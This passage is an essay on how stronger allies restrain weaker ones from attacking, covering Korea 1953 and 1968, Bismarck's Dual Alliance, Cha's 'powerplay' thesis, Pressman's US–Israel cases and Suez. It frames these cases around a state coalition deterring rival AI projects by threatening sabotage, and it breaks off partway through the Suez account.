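# How patrons restrain allies that want to attack first, and what this means for strikes on AI projects

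## What it means for one ally to restrain another

Alliance restraint is one ally's attempt to keep another from starting a war or taking some other military step that the first ally thinks dangerous. In January 1968, a North Korean team sent to kill South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, got within 300 yards of his residence, the Blue House. Two days later, North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the USS *Pueblo*. Park wanted to retaliate, and President Lyndon Johnson's envoy Cyrus Vance arrived in Seoul on 11 February to restrain him. According to the *Memorandum From Cyrus R. Vance to President Johnson*, Park asked for a pledge that the United States would join in "instant, punitive, and retaliatory actions" after any further raid on that scale. Vance refused. He left on 15 February with Park's assurance that South Korea would not retaliate for the January raid and would consult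 Washington before responding to another, though Park would not promise to take Washington's advice.

The same problem may come up over artificial intelligence. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects. One member of a coalition might want to go beyond threats and strike. Which of the methods that strong states have used to restrain allies like Park would hold that member back, and how much can we learn about this from the older cases?

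### Patrons, clients and what counts as success

The patron is the stronger ally, and the client is the weaker one that depends on it for security. (Some scholars write "protector" and "protégé".) In the cases most relevant here, the client wants to attack. A patron and client may have no treaty between them. Jeremy Pressman's study of restraint, *Warring Friends* (2008), lists five components of an alliance: shared interest, an exchange of benefits, security cooperation, written agreements and an expectation that the tie will last. An alliance need not have all five, though shared interest alone is not enough. Because states can be allies without signing anything, Pressman can treat the United States and Israel as allies although they have no mutual defence treaty.

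Pressman defines restraint as a diplomatic effort to get an ally to give up a military policy that it has proposed or already begun. He counts arms sales, building nuclear weapons and forming new alliances as military policies, along with war. He also includes efforts that the ally only anticipates, so a client that shelves a plan because it guesses its patron would object presumably counts as restrained, although such cases may leave little trace in the archives. A weaker ally can also restrain a stronger one. In 1954 the United States was willing to intervene for the French at Dien Bien Phu only alongside Britain, and it stayed out when Britain refused.

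Pressman counts an attempt at restraint as a failure if the ally goes ahead over the objection, and as a success if the ally drops the policy, modifies it or accepts a substitute. The rule is easy to apply but rather generous, since it counts as a success a case where an ally planned to bomb ten sites and bombed two. It also doesn't establish that the patron caused the change, because the ally may have had its own reasons for holding back. Only evidence of what the ally's leaders were thinking can distinguish the two explanations.

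Judging restraint at one moment also leaves out how long it will last. By Pressman's rule Vance succeeded, because Park did not retaliate for the January raid. Yet Vance called the longer-term prospect of a South Korean attack "troublesome, ominous, and dangerous". Of the six American attempts to restrain Israel that Pressman studies, three succeeded, in 1973, 1977 and 1991. He attributes the difference mainly to whether the stronger ally actually used its resources. He chose these episodes in order to explain them, so they are no guide to how often restraint succeeds in general.

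### Entrapment and abandonment

The usual explanation for why patrons restrain allies comes from Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), and it is that they fear entrapment. Entrapment is being drawn into a war by an ally's actions, over interests that one does not share or shares only in part. Abandonment is being left without the support that an ally promised. Snyder took both terms from Michael Mandelbaum and made them standard. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A state that draws close to its ally to avoid losing it takes on more of the ally's quarrels, and a state that keeps its distance risks being abandoned.

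A patron also has to consider the rival, which makes restraint harder. Snyder observed that a vague commitment gives more bargaining power over an ally, while a firm and explicit one gives more leverage over an adversary. The patron wants to restrain the client without alienating it and deter the rival without provoking it, but what it tells one government may leak to the other. Firm support can also produce emboldenment, in which the ally takes more risks because it expects protection.

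Both fears were present in Seoul. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the mission, the South Koreans had asked for an envoy to demonstrate the American commitment. The instructions that Johnson approved, which survive as a *Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, addressed both fears in one paragraph, which said that the United States would not abandon South Korea and would stay in greater strength than before, and that Park must not let his officers do anything rash that could start fighting along the border.

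Scholars disagree about how often entrapment happens. In *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, a review of the research for the RAND Corporation, Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) reported that scholars had not identified any war in which the United States fought for an ally emboldened by an American commitment. They did find a looser process, in which Washington fought partly to protect its reputation for keeping promises or came to treat an ally's interests as its own. That process contributed to the American wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya.

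Tudor Onea (2024), in *How to entrap your protector*, replies that the sceptics have searched only among formal alliances. His counter-example is the Ottoman Empire in 1853, which on his account deliberately risked defeat by Russia to force Britain to rescue it, and so brought Britain into the Crimean War. He calls this classic entrapment and distinguishes it from emboldenment, where the client assumes that help will come but has no scheme to force it.

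One well-argued case does not show that entrapment is common, but the scarcity of cases is hard to interpret. Priebe and her colleagues also found that the United States had put conditions into its treaties with allies it thought risky, and had used military and economic aid to restrain some of them, with mixed results. If such precautions work even part of the time, there will have been fewer entrapments than there would have been without them. Pressman (2002), in *Leashes or lemmings?*, the dissertation that preceded his book, made the related point that any assessment of how alliances affect peace should count the wars that allies prevented as well as those they spread.

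States also restrain allies for reasons other than fear of entrapment. In *Friends Against Friends* (2025), James Kwoun examines the Suez crisis of 1956 and the Iraq crisis of 2002–03, when states publicly opposed close allies who were moving against fairly weak and isolated adversaries. These states had little reason to fear escalation. Kwoun argues that they objected because each crisis had become tied to a separate disagreement within the alliance and threatened to set a precedent for it. If he is right, a patron may try to restrain a client even when the client's attack seems unlikely to drag the patron into a conflict.

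### How restraint differs from deterrence and mediation

A state that wants to stop an enemy from using force relies on deterrence, a threat meant to prevent an act, or compellence, a threat meant to make the enemy halt or undo one. Either may involve a threat of force. According to Pressman, restraining an ally differs because an ally may coerce its partner but will almost never threaten to attack it. Snyder notes that while deterrence can involve threatening force against an opponent, a patron can restrain an ally by threatening not to use force on its behalf. A patron therefore gives up its heaviest threat, but it has better access to an ally than to an enemy. Pressman points out that allies exchange information, can watch each other more closely than strangers can, and have many other dealings in which one side can offer or refuse a favour.

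A third state may also try to keep two rivals from fighting without siding firmly with either. Timothy Crawford named this pivotal deterrence in a 2003 book of that title, and Jeffrey Knopf's 2006 review of the book explains how it works. The third state, the pivot, must be strong enough to affect the outcome of a war between the rivals, and they must fear each other more than they fear it. If State A would fight only with the pivot's help, the pivot can stop it by threatening to stay neutral. If State A would fight as long as the pivot stayed neutral, the pivot has to threaten to join State B. The pivot must make one of these threats to each rival without undermining its threat to the other, so it stays ambiguous about what it would do. Crawford counts Bismarck's efforts to keep Austria and Russia from war in the 1870s among the successes. He expects pivotal deterrence to fail when either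 rival can find another useful ally.

A patron, by contrast, has already taken a side. But the boundary between the two is blurred. Crawford describes a "straddle" version of his strategy that Pressman considers very close to alliance restraint, and a patron that hints it might not honour its commitment is using the pivot's method.

Mediation is less similar to restraint. A mediator helps two parties towards a settlement, and Knopf notes that a pivot differs from a mediator in relying on threats. A patron that restrains its client may also use threats, and it need not settle the dispute. North and South Korea, for example, were no closer to agreement when Vance flew home.

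### The kinds of lever

A lever is something that the patron can give, withhold or threaten in order to change the client's decision. There are six main kinds.

- The patron can deny means, withholding the aircraft, munitions, fuel or intelligence that the attack would need.
- It can deny protection, as General Charles Bonesteel, the American commander in South Korea, did when he told Park's military chiefs that if they acted alone he would have to recommend the withdrawal of American troops (the warning appears in the State Department's *Notes of the President's Meeting With Cyrus R. Vance*).
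- It can punish, by cutting aid or trade or by imposing some other cost on a client that goes ahead.
- It can pay for the client's patience with money, weapons or diplomatic support.
- It can offer a substitute, meaning another way to meet the danger that the attack would have removed, such as the better barrier against infiltrators that Vance recommended for the Korean border.
- It can hold a veto or command, either through an agreement that requires its consent before the client's forces move or, as in South Korea, through operational control, the authority to direct another state's forces in the field.

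Patrons often use several methods of restraint together. When Iraq attacked Israel during the 1991 Gulf War, the United States offered Israel inducements and threatened punitive measures to keep it from responding.

### Preventive attacks and other reasons to strike

Clients want to attack for different reasons, and a method of restraint that suits one reason may do little against another. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, and is launched when the rival is not about to attack. In *Preventive War* (2011), Jack Levy ties the idea specifically to an unfavourable shift in military power and describes its logic as "better now than later". One of his examples is Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

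A pre-emptive attack, like the one the United States restrained Israel from launching in 1973, is meant to forestall an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. Levy distinguishes pre-emptors, who do not want a war but think they have no choice, from preventers, who want one soon to avoid a worse one later. Retaliation responds to an attack that has already happened, and Park was planning this in 1968. A war of reunification aims to take territory and rule it. According to Vance, the North Korean leader Kim Il-Sung had publicly declared that he would reunite Korea by force by 1970.

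Most well-documented cases of restraint are not purely preventive. Pressman's case studies of Anglo-American and American-Israeli relations cover ten episodes, and none is mainly about a client's wish to destroy a rival's weapons programme. The clearest preventive war he mentions is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Levy judged fear of an Iraqi nuclear capability to be the primary public rationale for that war, but the allies urging restraint were much weaker than the United States. Purely preventive cases are also scarce outside the restraint literature. Levy says he can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself.

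The historical cases are better evidence of how a lever works than of how well it would work on a preventive attacker. One reason is that delay, which can cool a client's anger, is what a preventive attacker fears. In a *Telegram From the Embassy in Korea to the Department of State*, Ambassador William Porter reported that tensions had eased over the five and a half hours of Vance's first meeting with Park. A client watching a rival's reactor near completion has less to gain from a long talk. A preventive attacker may also depend less on its patron. A client that hopes to conquer the other half of its country will probably need its patron's army and supplies, but a client may be able to carry out a single air raid alone.

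Some differences point the other way, though. When no assault is imminent, a state may have time to find allies or build up its own arms instead, and Levy argues that these options reduce its incentive to attack. A rapid shift in power leaves less time for them. Leaders also have to accept the harms of war now for a benefit that may never come. Levy quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought such gambles "normally most uncharacteristic of politicians", but Levy adds that people tend to take bigger risks when they expect to lose something, as a declining state does.

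Arms supplies complicate restraint. Vance told Johnson that their dilemma was how far to build up South Korea's forces when doing so also increased its capacity to strike. Refusing arms is at least a coherent policy when a client wants revenge, but when a client fears a rival's growth, refusing them removes one of its alternatives to war. After Czechoslovakia sold arms to Egypt in 1955, Israel looked for weapons of its own, and Levy finds that its failure to get them from France or the United States strengthened its leaders' incentive to attack.

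## Alliances formed to control the new ally

Patrons usually restrain allies they already have, but a state may also form an alliance partly to control a partner that worries it. In *Alliances, 1815–1945: Weapons of Power and Tools of Management* (1976, reprinted 2004), the historian Paul Schroeder argued that alliances in this period limited, to some degree, what the allies themselves could do, and that this was often the main reason one of them signed. He called such alliances pacts of restraint. The usual view had been that states ally to add another state's strength to their own.

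A state outside an alliance can only advise or threaten. Once it becomes an ally, it also has a claim to be consulted, and it can interpret its promise of help narrowly or withdraw it. The great powers managed one another in a similar way after 1815 through the Concert of Europe. Kevin McMillan (2007), in a conference paper on the Concert, calls this "restraint via intimacy."

Patricia Weitsman, in *Dangerous Alliances* (2004), extended the idea to states that threaten each other and ally to manage their hostility, which she calls tethering. Austria-Hungary and Italy are a plausible example, since they joined the same alliance in 1882 although many Italians wanted Austrian territory. Outsiders may think such allies are united when they are mostly worried about each other. The problem in Seoul in 1968 was slightly different, because the patron feared what its client might do to a third state.

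In a 1999 study of attempts to mediate international crises, Christopher Gelpi examined whether alliances give this kind of control. He found that powerful mediators did better when allied with one of the disputants than when neutral. That fits Schroeder's claim, although mediators may step in mostly where they already have influence.

It is harder to show that a state signed a particular treaty to control its ally. Governments seldom announce this motive, so the evidence has to come from what leaders said in private or from terms that a purely defensive alliance would not need.

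### Bismarck and Austria-Hungary

The Dual Alliance of October 1879 between Germany and Austria-Hungary is the standard example. Each state promised to fight with its full strength if Russia attacked the other. If another power, such as France, attacked, the ally had to observe only benevolent neutrality unless Russia joined in. The treaty did not oblige Germany to help Austria in a war that Austria started.

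This suited Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor. He wanted Austria to survive as a great power, but he did not want to fight Russia over the Balkans, where Austria and Russia were rivals. Mitchell (2023) argues that Bismarck and the earlier Austrian statesman Metternich, at their height, used alliances and great-power diplomacy to make a major war unlikely, while other statesmen mostly sought an advantage over one rival before turning to the next.

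The alliance came under strain in the winter of 1887–88. Austria and Russia had quarrelled over Bulgaria, Russia was moving troops towards the Austrian border, and senior officers in both Vienna and Berlin wanted to attack before Russia grew stronger. Bismarck refused to support a preventive war. He told the Austrians that the treaty covered only a Russian attack, and he would not let talks between the two general staffs broaden it. In February 1888 the two governments published the text, which they had kept secret.

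Publishing the treaty eased Snyder's trade-off between deterring a rival and keeping leverage over an ally. Russia could now see that attacking Austria would mean war with Germany, and Austria could see that it would fight alone if it attacked. A conditional promise can therefore be firm towards both sides. It works only if everyone can tell who started the war, and an ally that wants help has a reason to obscure this, for instance by provoking the rival into attacking first.

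No war followed, but the treaty was not the only reason. Austria's foreign minister, Gustav Kálnoky, was also wary of war. Bismarck had also signed a secret treaty with Russia in June 1887, under which Germany would stay neutral if Austria attacked Russia. He could threaten to abandon Austria because he had Russia as an alternative partner.

Germany had let that second treaty lapse in 1890, but the Dual Alliance still had the same form in July 1914. After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne, Austria wanted to crush Serbia, which Russia was likely to defend. On 5 and 6 July, Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised to support Austria whatever it decided to do. This promise went well beyond the treaty, which did not oblige Germany to back an attack on Serbia. At the end of the month Bethmann urged the Austrians to halt at Belgrade and accept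 mediation, but they had already declared war. Meanwhile the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, was urging them to mobilise against Russia.

Historians still argue about why German leaders did this. Austria was by then their only dependable ally among the great powers, and they feared losing it. Some also saw reason to fight Russia before it grew stronger. Either way, Germany hardly tried to restrain Austria until it was too late. In 1887, the treaty had given Bismarck grounds to refuse Austria, and he did. Too much changed between then and 1914 for the comparison to isolate one cause, but it does count against the idea that a defensive treaty restrains an ally even when the patron is unwilling to refuse.

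### Cha's powerplay argument

Victor Cha, a political scientist who also worked on Asia at the US National Security Council, developed the fullest modern version of Schroeder's idea. In his article *Powerplay* (2009), Cha uses the title word to mean building an unequal alliance that gives the stronger state as much control as possible over what the weaker one does. He wanted to explain why the United States joined one large alliance in Europe, NATO, but made separate treaties in Asia with Japan in 1951, South Korea in 1953 and Taiwan in 1954. People call the Asian arrangement "hub and spokes" because each ally had a close tie to Washington and few ties to the others.

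The argument begins with the fear of entrapment. South Korea's first president, Syngman Rhee, and Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, were reliable anti-communists, but both had doubtful legitimacy at home and both wanted to reverse the outcome of a civil war. Rhee talked openly of marching north. The United States cared most about Western Europe and did not want a large war on the Asian mainland. Cha argues in *Powerplay* (2016), the book that grew out of the article, that it allied with the two governments both to contain communism and to stop them from starting such a war. (His account of Japan is different. Nobody expected Japan to start a war, and what Washington wanted was a say in how the country recovered.)

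Cha argues that the United States allied with governments that might entrap it, rather than staying out, because of the domino theory, the belief that if one small country fell to communism its neighbours would follow. In a 2016 talk about the book, he said this belief took hold in Washington after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. From then on, he argued, American leaders thought they would have to rescue Rhee or Chiang even from trouble of their own making. A patron that expects to be dragged into a war anyway loses little by signing a treaty, and it gains some influence over whether the war starts.

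The reasoning holds up if the belief was that strong, and for Korea the evidence is mixed. Yasuhiro Izumikawa (2020), in *Network Connections and the Emergence of the Hub-and-Spokes Alliance System in East Asia*, cites an American planning document of July 1953 that compared a divided Korea, with the South as a military ally, to a unified and neutral Korea with no American troops. The planners preferred the neutral Korea. They assumed that the South's government would survive largely unchanged, so they were not proposing to let the South fall. But they would evidently have been happy to do without the alliance.

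Cha next argues that a close tie makes the client dependent, and that this dependence gives the patron control. The patron supplies money, weapons and political backing until the client can't easily manage without them. The patron can then raise or lower the supply whenever the client looks likely to act alone. In Cha's example, President Dwight Eisenhower held up a shipment of aircraft until Chiang promised to stop funding guerrillas in Burma who were raiding China. Cha admits that such efforts did not always succeed.

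One objection is that balancing against communism is enough to explain these treaties, without a theory of control. The United States was signing up allies around the edge of the communist bloc, and South Korea and Taiwan were on that edge. Cha agrees that defence was one purpose of the treaties. He calls it the front end of the powerplay and control the back end. This makes his theory hard to refute, because evidence of a defensive motive fits it as well. The Korean documents help because they contain evidence of something that Washington demanded for the sake of control and did not need for defence.

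Finally, Cha argues that an alliance with many members would dilute the patron's control. He thinks small states can best restrain a great power by tying it into a group with common rules, while a great power can best restrain small states by dealing with them one at a time, because in a group it has to consult the other members and win their agreement. He notes that Rhee, Chiang and the Philippine president Elpidio Quirino all proposed some kind of Asian NATO, and that Washington showed little enthusiasm.

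Izumikawa thinks this step is wrong, and he has good evidence from the years after the first treaties. In December 1954 Eisenhower's National Security Council approved a policy of forming a collective defence arrangement in the western Pacific as soon as possible, with the Philippines, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea as members. American officials kept that goal into the early 1960s, mainly because they wanted their allies to carry more of the cost. Izumikawa argues that the allies prevented it. Japan would not commit to defending its neighbours, and Rhee refused to join anything that included Japan. Each government already had American protection, which was worth far more to it than anything the others could offer, so it had little reason to promise to protect them.

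Cha discusses an earlier plan, the Pacific Ocean pact of 1950–51, but he dismisses it as window dressing, and that doesn't address the later plans. However, Izumikawa's own evidence gives Cha some support. Izumikawa reports that American officials saw a greater risk of entrapment by South Korea and Taiwan as one drawback of a wider pact, so they had the worry Cha describes, even though it didn't settle the question. Rhee, at least, also wanted an alliance for attacking the communist states, which a patron trying to restrain him would naturally have been reluctant to support.

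There are other explanations for why Asia had no NATO. Cha used to teach several of them himself:

- Europe had one continuous land front, while Asia's was partly at sea.
- China complicated the contest between the two superpowers.
- Asian countries traded little with one another.
- American planners found it harder to imagine sitting down with Asians as equals.

He now objects that these describe the circumstances but leave out the choice American leaders made. Francis Sempa, reviewing *Powerplay* for the Asian Review of Books, thinks little needs explaining, because two-party alliances have been normal through most of history and NATO is the exception.

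This dispute matters less for the study of restraint than it may seem, because the United States could have used a treaty to control Rhee even if it would have preferred a regional alliance or never had a general plan for Asia. Finding out whether it did so requires evidence about Korea in 1953.

### Syngman Rhee and the treaty of 1953

By the spring of 1953 the Korean War was close to an armistice that would leave the country divided. Rhee opposed it. On 3 April, according to Izumikawa, his foreign minister indicated to the Americans that South Korea would cooperate only in return for a defence treaty. The CIA's *Reaction of Syngman Rhee to Truce Talks* (1953), a memorandum of 30 April, passed on a more alarming message, that if there was a truce without unification, Rhee would order his army to march alone to the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China.

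South Korea's army was then fighting under the United Nations Command, which an American general led. On 4 May, the commander of the US Eighth Army, Maxwell Taylor, submitted a contingency plan, *Outline Plan Everready* (1953), in case that arrangement broke down. It covered what to do if South Korean forces ignored orders, acted independently or turned on the UN troops. The possible responses ranged from speaking to the South Korean chief of staff, through cutting off fuel and ammunition, grounding the South Korean air force and detaining disloyal military and civilian leaders, to, at the extreme, proclaiming a military government in the name of the United Nations.

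American officials discussed the plan on 29 May. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* from that meeting shows that Rhee was among the leaders who might be taken into custody. General J. Lawton Collins, the army chief of staff, read out a telegram from Mark Clark, the UN commander, about what Rhee could do. Clark thought the South Koreans would probably run out of supplies in about three days if they launched a ground offensive alone. But Rhee could also free North Korean prisoners, pull his troops out of the UN Command, stir up riots, or harass the communists by air and sea. Clark said the air and naval harassment would be difficult to stop.

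Clark's list shows that the United States could control some of Rhee's actions better than others. Rhee depended on American supplies for a military campaign, so the United States could have ended one quickly by withholding them, but he needed much less help to wreck the armistice.

Collins saw three options: offer Rhee a treaty, take over his government, or withdraw from Korea. Walter Robertson of the State Department asked what authority they had to take over and whether doing so would make them the aggressors. Collins feared that the communists would attack during a withdrawal, and his colleague H. Freeman Matthews mentioned the political damage of giving up a country after fighting for it for three years. Neither man mentioned other countries falling. Their reasons for staying had more to do with the war the United States was already in than with the domino theory.

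Collins would rather have taken Rhee into custody. He disliked the idea of a treaty because it would be an open admission that Rhee had "the whip hand". Admiral Donald Duncan replied that an uncontrolled Rhee could cause a disastrous military defeat, and that a treaty might be worth it to restrain him. U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department added that they needed only to promise to negotiate, and could keep using the treaty to put pressure on Rhee until they signed it.

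Eisenhower had turned down Rhee's request for a treaty on 22 May, but he changed his mind on 30 May. General Clyde Eddleman recorded in his *Memorandum for the Record* (1953) that the president promptly approved the offer of a treaty on three conditions. South Korea had to accept the armistice, cooperate in carrying it out, and leave its forces under the operational control of the UN commander until both governments agreed this was no longer necessary. Washington also decided against a UN military government. Collins told Clark this by telegram, but left him free to take other steps to protect his troops if South Korea's army or politicians turned against their own government.

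These conditions are the best evidence for Cha's theory. American command over South Korean troops was also useful for defence, so it would be weak evidence on its own. But Eisenhower's advisers, who had not initially wanted a defence treaty with South Korea, recommended one because they feared what its president would do without it.

The same documents show a client controlling its patron, or at least extracting concessions from it. Izumikawa calls this coercive binding. A state that badly needs protection and has little to offer in return may use threats to get it, because it loses little if they fail. Korean War Online's history of the armistice describes South Korea and the United States as dependent on each other, since South Korea needed American aid to exist and the United States had too much at stake to walk away. Cha's argument holds only if the client is the more dependent of the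 two. Rhee was, but he could still do a great deal of damage.

On 18 June Rhee freed about 27,000 North Korean prisoners, as Clark had warned he might. The communist side had been demanding their return, and the release nearly ruined the negotiations. Izumikawa concludes that Rhee was at least partly trying to force the Americans into a treaty, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of this motive. Eisenhower had approved the offer of a treaty nearly three weeks earlier, so the release can't explain that concession, though fear of something like it may. The treaty was to come after the armistice, but a State Department record of a later meeting with the Joint Chiefs shows that officials were willing to conclude it beforehand if that would change Rhee's mind.

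After again considering a coup, the Americans formally proposed a treaty in July. The fighting stopped that month, and the two governments signed the treaty in October. Like the Dual Alliance, it promised help only if the ally was attacked, so the United States had no obligation to support South Korea if it attacked first.

The treaty with the United States does not seem to have changed what Rhee wanted. In a memorandum to his diplomats of 14 August 1953, he predicted that the armistice would fail and said that he wanted to renew the war. In late October he turned down a defence treaty that Taiwan had drafted and suggested an offensive alliance instead. But he asked Taiwan to attack first, saying that the American treaty prevented him from doing so. This is about as close as any client in the record comes to admitting that a pact of restraint worked, although the treaty was also a convenient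 excuse for letting Chiang take the risk.

American officials did not trust the treaty to restrain Rhee. That October, after signing the treaty, they revised Everready and made it harsher in some ways. According to Scott's memorandum on the *Revised plan Ever Ready*, the Eighth Army commander could now order the bombing of South Korean ammunition depots. He could also recommend a naval blockade, aid cuts, a freeze on South Korea's dollar and sterling accounts, and the withdrawal of recognition from Rhee's government. In an August 1954 letter to General James Van Fleet, Rhee complained about the American commitment and set out his own "plan for military action" in Korea.

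Rhee never carried it out, so by Pressman's rule restraint succeeded. It is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed, because the war had already made South Korea severely dependent on American supplies before anyone offered a treaty. The treaty added a promise of protection that Rhee could lose, and his consent to leave his army under an American commander.

Washington may also have had less to restrain than it feared. Han Pyo-wook, a South Korean diplomat who worked on relations with the United States, recalled that Rhee had thought the armistice inevitable and wanted a treaty before it was signed. If so, Rhee's threat to march to the Yalu was mainly a way to bargain. His approach to Taiwan suggests that he did want to fight, since by then he had his treaty and no longer needed the threat to get one, though he still wanted someone else to go first.

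## Why the stronger ally must use its power and not only hold it

Rhee's army could not have fought for long without American fuel and ammunition, and American officers had a plan for cutting them off. Patrons often have this much power over a client and never use it. In *Warring Friends*, Pressman argues that this is the main reason attempts at restraint fail.

The United States was far stronger than Israel throughout the period Pressman studies, yet it held Israel back in 1973 and 1991 and not in 1967 or 1982. This record doesn't fit either of two views about alliances. Some scholars expect the stronger ally to get its way, as strong states usually do in world politics. Others expect the weaker ally to do surprisingly well, because alliances have norms and institutions that oblige the stronger partner to listen.

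Pressman's explanation is power mobilization. To restrain an ally, the patron has to use its resources, for example by delaying a shipment, threatening to cut aid or sending missiles of its own. Being stronger isn't enough, and neither is persuasion. Pressman also thinks scholars have misread alliance institutions, which he sees more as a means of applying power than as a limit on it.

A patron may have reasons not to use its power, or may not get the chance. Pressman's case studies led him to four conditions:

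- The client has not deceived the patron. A patron that doesn't know what its client is planning can't threaten it in time.
- The patron's leaders agree with each other. If they send different messages, the client can listen to the one it prefers.
- Restraint serves the patron's highest security goals. Coercing an ally is costly, and a patron with more urgent business elsewhere may not think it worthwhile.
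- The patron supplies a substitute where the client needs one. This may take as many resources as a threat would.

The need for a substitute arises only when the stronger ally is restraining the weaker one. The other three conditions also apply when the weaker ally tries to restrain the stronger one. In that case, mobilizing power means that the stronger ally goes ahead despite the weaker ally's objection.

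Much of this concerns politics inside the patron's government, which was a change from Pressman's earlier work. In his 2002 dissertation, he proposed a "rational restraint theory" based on capabilities, interests and communication. He modelled it on rational deterrence theory, in which a threat works if a state can carry it out, cares enough to do so and communicates this. He tested his theory on Iran in 1951, Indochina in 1954 and Suez in 1956, and judged that it explained these cases better than power alone, alliance norms or domestic opinion did. In the book, he keeps capabilities and interests as resources and security goals, but gives communication a smaller role and divisions among leaders a larger one.

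A patron could meet all the conditions in the book and still fail to restrain its client if the client does not believe the patron will act.

### Six American attempts to restrain Israel

Below are Pressman's six outcomes, with the condition that seems to have mattered most in each, judging by the general history of the episodes.

| Period | What Israel wanted to do | Outcome | Condition that held or failed |
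|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Develop nuclear weapons | Failure | Israel deceived American inspectors, and Washington had competing goals |
| 1967 | Attack Egypt | Failure | Washington did not produce a substitute, and Vietnam took priority |
| 1973 | Strike first against an expected Arab attack | Success | Restraint served a major American goal, and Israel expected to need American arms |
| 1977 | Keep forces in southern Lebanon | Success | Washington knew what Israel was doing and was willing to threaten arms supplies |
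| 1982 | Invade Lebanon | Failure | American leaders disagreed, and Israel misled them about its aims |
| 1991 | Retaliate against Iraq | Success | All four conditions largely held |

Israel's nuclear programme is the only one of the six cases that involves a weapons project, though the project was the client's own. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned Israel's leaders that American support would suffer unless inspectors could visit the reactor at Dimona. American teams visited several times during the 1960s, but the Israelis hid the underground plant for separating plutonium. In 1969 President Richard Nixon in effect agreed to stop pressing so long as Israel neither tested nor announced a weapon.

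Deception explains only part of this, because American officials had suspicions they chose not to pursue. Taliaferro's *Defending Frenemies* compares how American presidents from Kennedy to George H. W. Bush dealt with nuclear programmes in Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. He argues that they coerced or accommodated an ally depending on their larger aims, which in the Middle East meant containing Soviet influence. This is close to Pressman's condition about the patron's highest goals.

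In May 1967 Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's route to the Red Sea. The United States had given Israel assurances about passage through the straits in 1957. Such assurances are typical of the relationship. According to Brookings' *The Road to War* (2016), it rests mainly on private letters from presidents to Israeli prime ministers, and later presidents broke some of the promises in them. President Johnson asked Israel to wait while he tried to assemble an international naval force to reopen the straits, but few governments would join. *A Surprise Out of Zion?* (Bass, 2015) attributes Johnson's caution to fear of having to intervene in the Middle East while the Vietnam War was escalating. Israel attacked on 5 June.

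Johnson gained about two weeks, but the alternative to attacking that he had asked Israel to wait for never came. Bass also finds that Israel's long consultations with Washington made the Americans much more understanding once it attacked. A client may therefore consult its patron partly to soften the patron's reaction if it attacks anyway, and a patron that insists only on being consulted, as Vance did with Park, may be helping it do so.

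On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted to strike first from the air. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, mainly because she expected Israel to need American help and thought it would not come if Israel struck first. American officials had warned against a first strike, but she did not need a new threat from them to see the risk of losing their help.

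The pressure in 1977 was more direct. Israeli troops were supporting Christian militias in southern Lebanon with armoured vehicles that the United States had supplied for defensive use. President Jimmy Carter told Prime Minister Menachem Begin that further arms deliveries were at risk, and Begin withdrew the troops. Washington had good information and could respond to the misuse of its arms by withholding more. The operation was also small, so Israel gave up much less than it would have in 1967 or 1982.

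In 1982 the United States had neither the information nor the unity it needed to restrain Israel. Ariel Sharon, the Israeli defence minister, came to Washington in May and described plans for an invasion of Lebanon. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told him that Israel would need a clear provocation, which Sharon could take as conditional consent. Haig denied giving consent, and other officials were firmly against an invasion. Israel invaded in June and told Washington that it meant to clear a zone about 40 kilometres deep, but its army was soon outside Beirut.

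### Britain and the United States, 1951–1955

Britain was the client in 1951. Iran had nationalised the British-owned oil industry, and ministers in London considered sending troops to seize the refinery at Abadan. President Harry Truman's government would not support the use of force, partly because it feared that Soviet troops would enter Iran from the north. It sent Averell Harriman to look for a settlement instead. In September the British cabinet decided not to use force, reasoning that Britain could not risk a break with the United States over the issue. London had been open about its plans and the American position was clear, which is roughly what Pressman's theory requires.

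In 1954 and 1955 Britain tried to restrain the United States, its stronger ally. It succeeded over Dien Bien Phu, when Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about whether to fight and leaders in Congress wanted allies to take part. Britain then objected to new American commitments to Taiwan because it thought they might lead to war over small islands off the Chinese coast. The United States still signed a defence treaty with Taiwan in December 1954, and in January 1955 Congress authorised Eisenhower to use force to protect the island.

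Britain was just as weak relative to the United States in both disputes. Pressman would explain the different outcomes by American willingness to press ahead, which was half-hearted over Indochina in 1954 and firm over Taiwan in 1955. But Britain also had leverage in 1954 that it lacked in 1955, because Eisenhower had made British participation a condition of intervening in Indochina. A weaker ally can restrain a stronger one fairly easily if it only has to refuse to take part.

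Weaker allies have other methods too. In *Risks of Entrapment*, Peh, Park and Paik (2026) study how South Korea acted in three crises between the United States and North Korea since the Cold War. They argue that a weaker ally in this position coordinates with its patron while promoting peaceful alternatives, seeking international support and offering the adversary incentives to negotiate.

### Suez, 1956

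On 26 July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Its main shareholders were the British government and French investors. Britain and France began preparing to retake the canal by force. The French had another grievance against Nasser, whom they suspected of giving material help to the revolt against them in Algeria, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes.

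Eisenhower wrote to the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, within days to advise against using force. As alternatives, his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, helped organise a conference in London in August and in September proposed an association of canal users that would manage passage and collect tolls. Nasser rejected outside control. On 2 October Dulles said publicly that the users' plan had never had any "teeth", if that meant the use of force, and Eden concluded that the Americans were stalling.

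All this was diplomacy and argument. Washington had not told London what consequences it would face if it invaded. Harold Macmillan, the British finance minister, met Eisenhower in late September and came home believing that the president would make no serious trouble.

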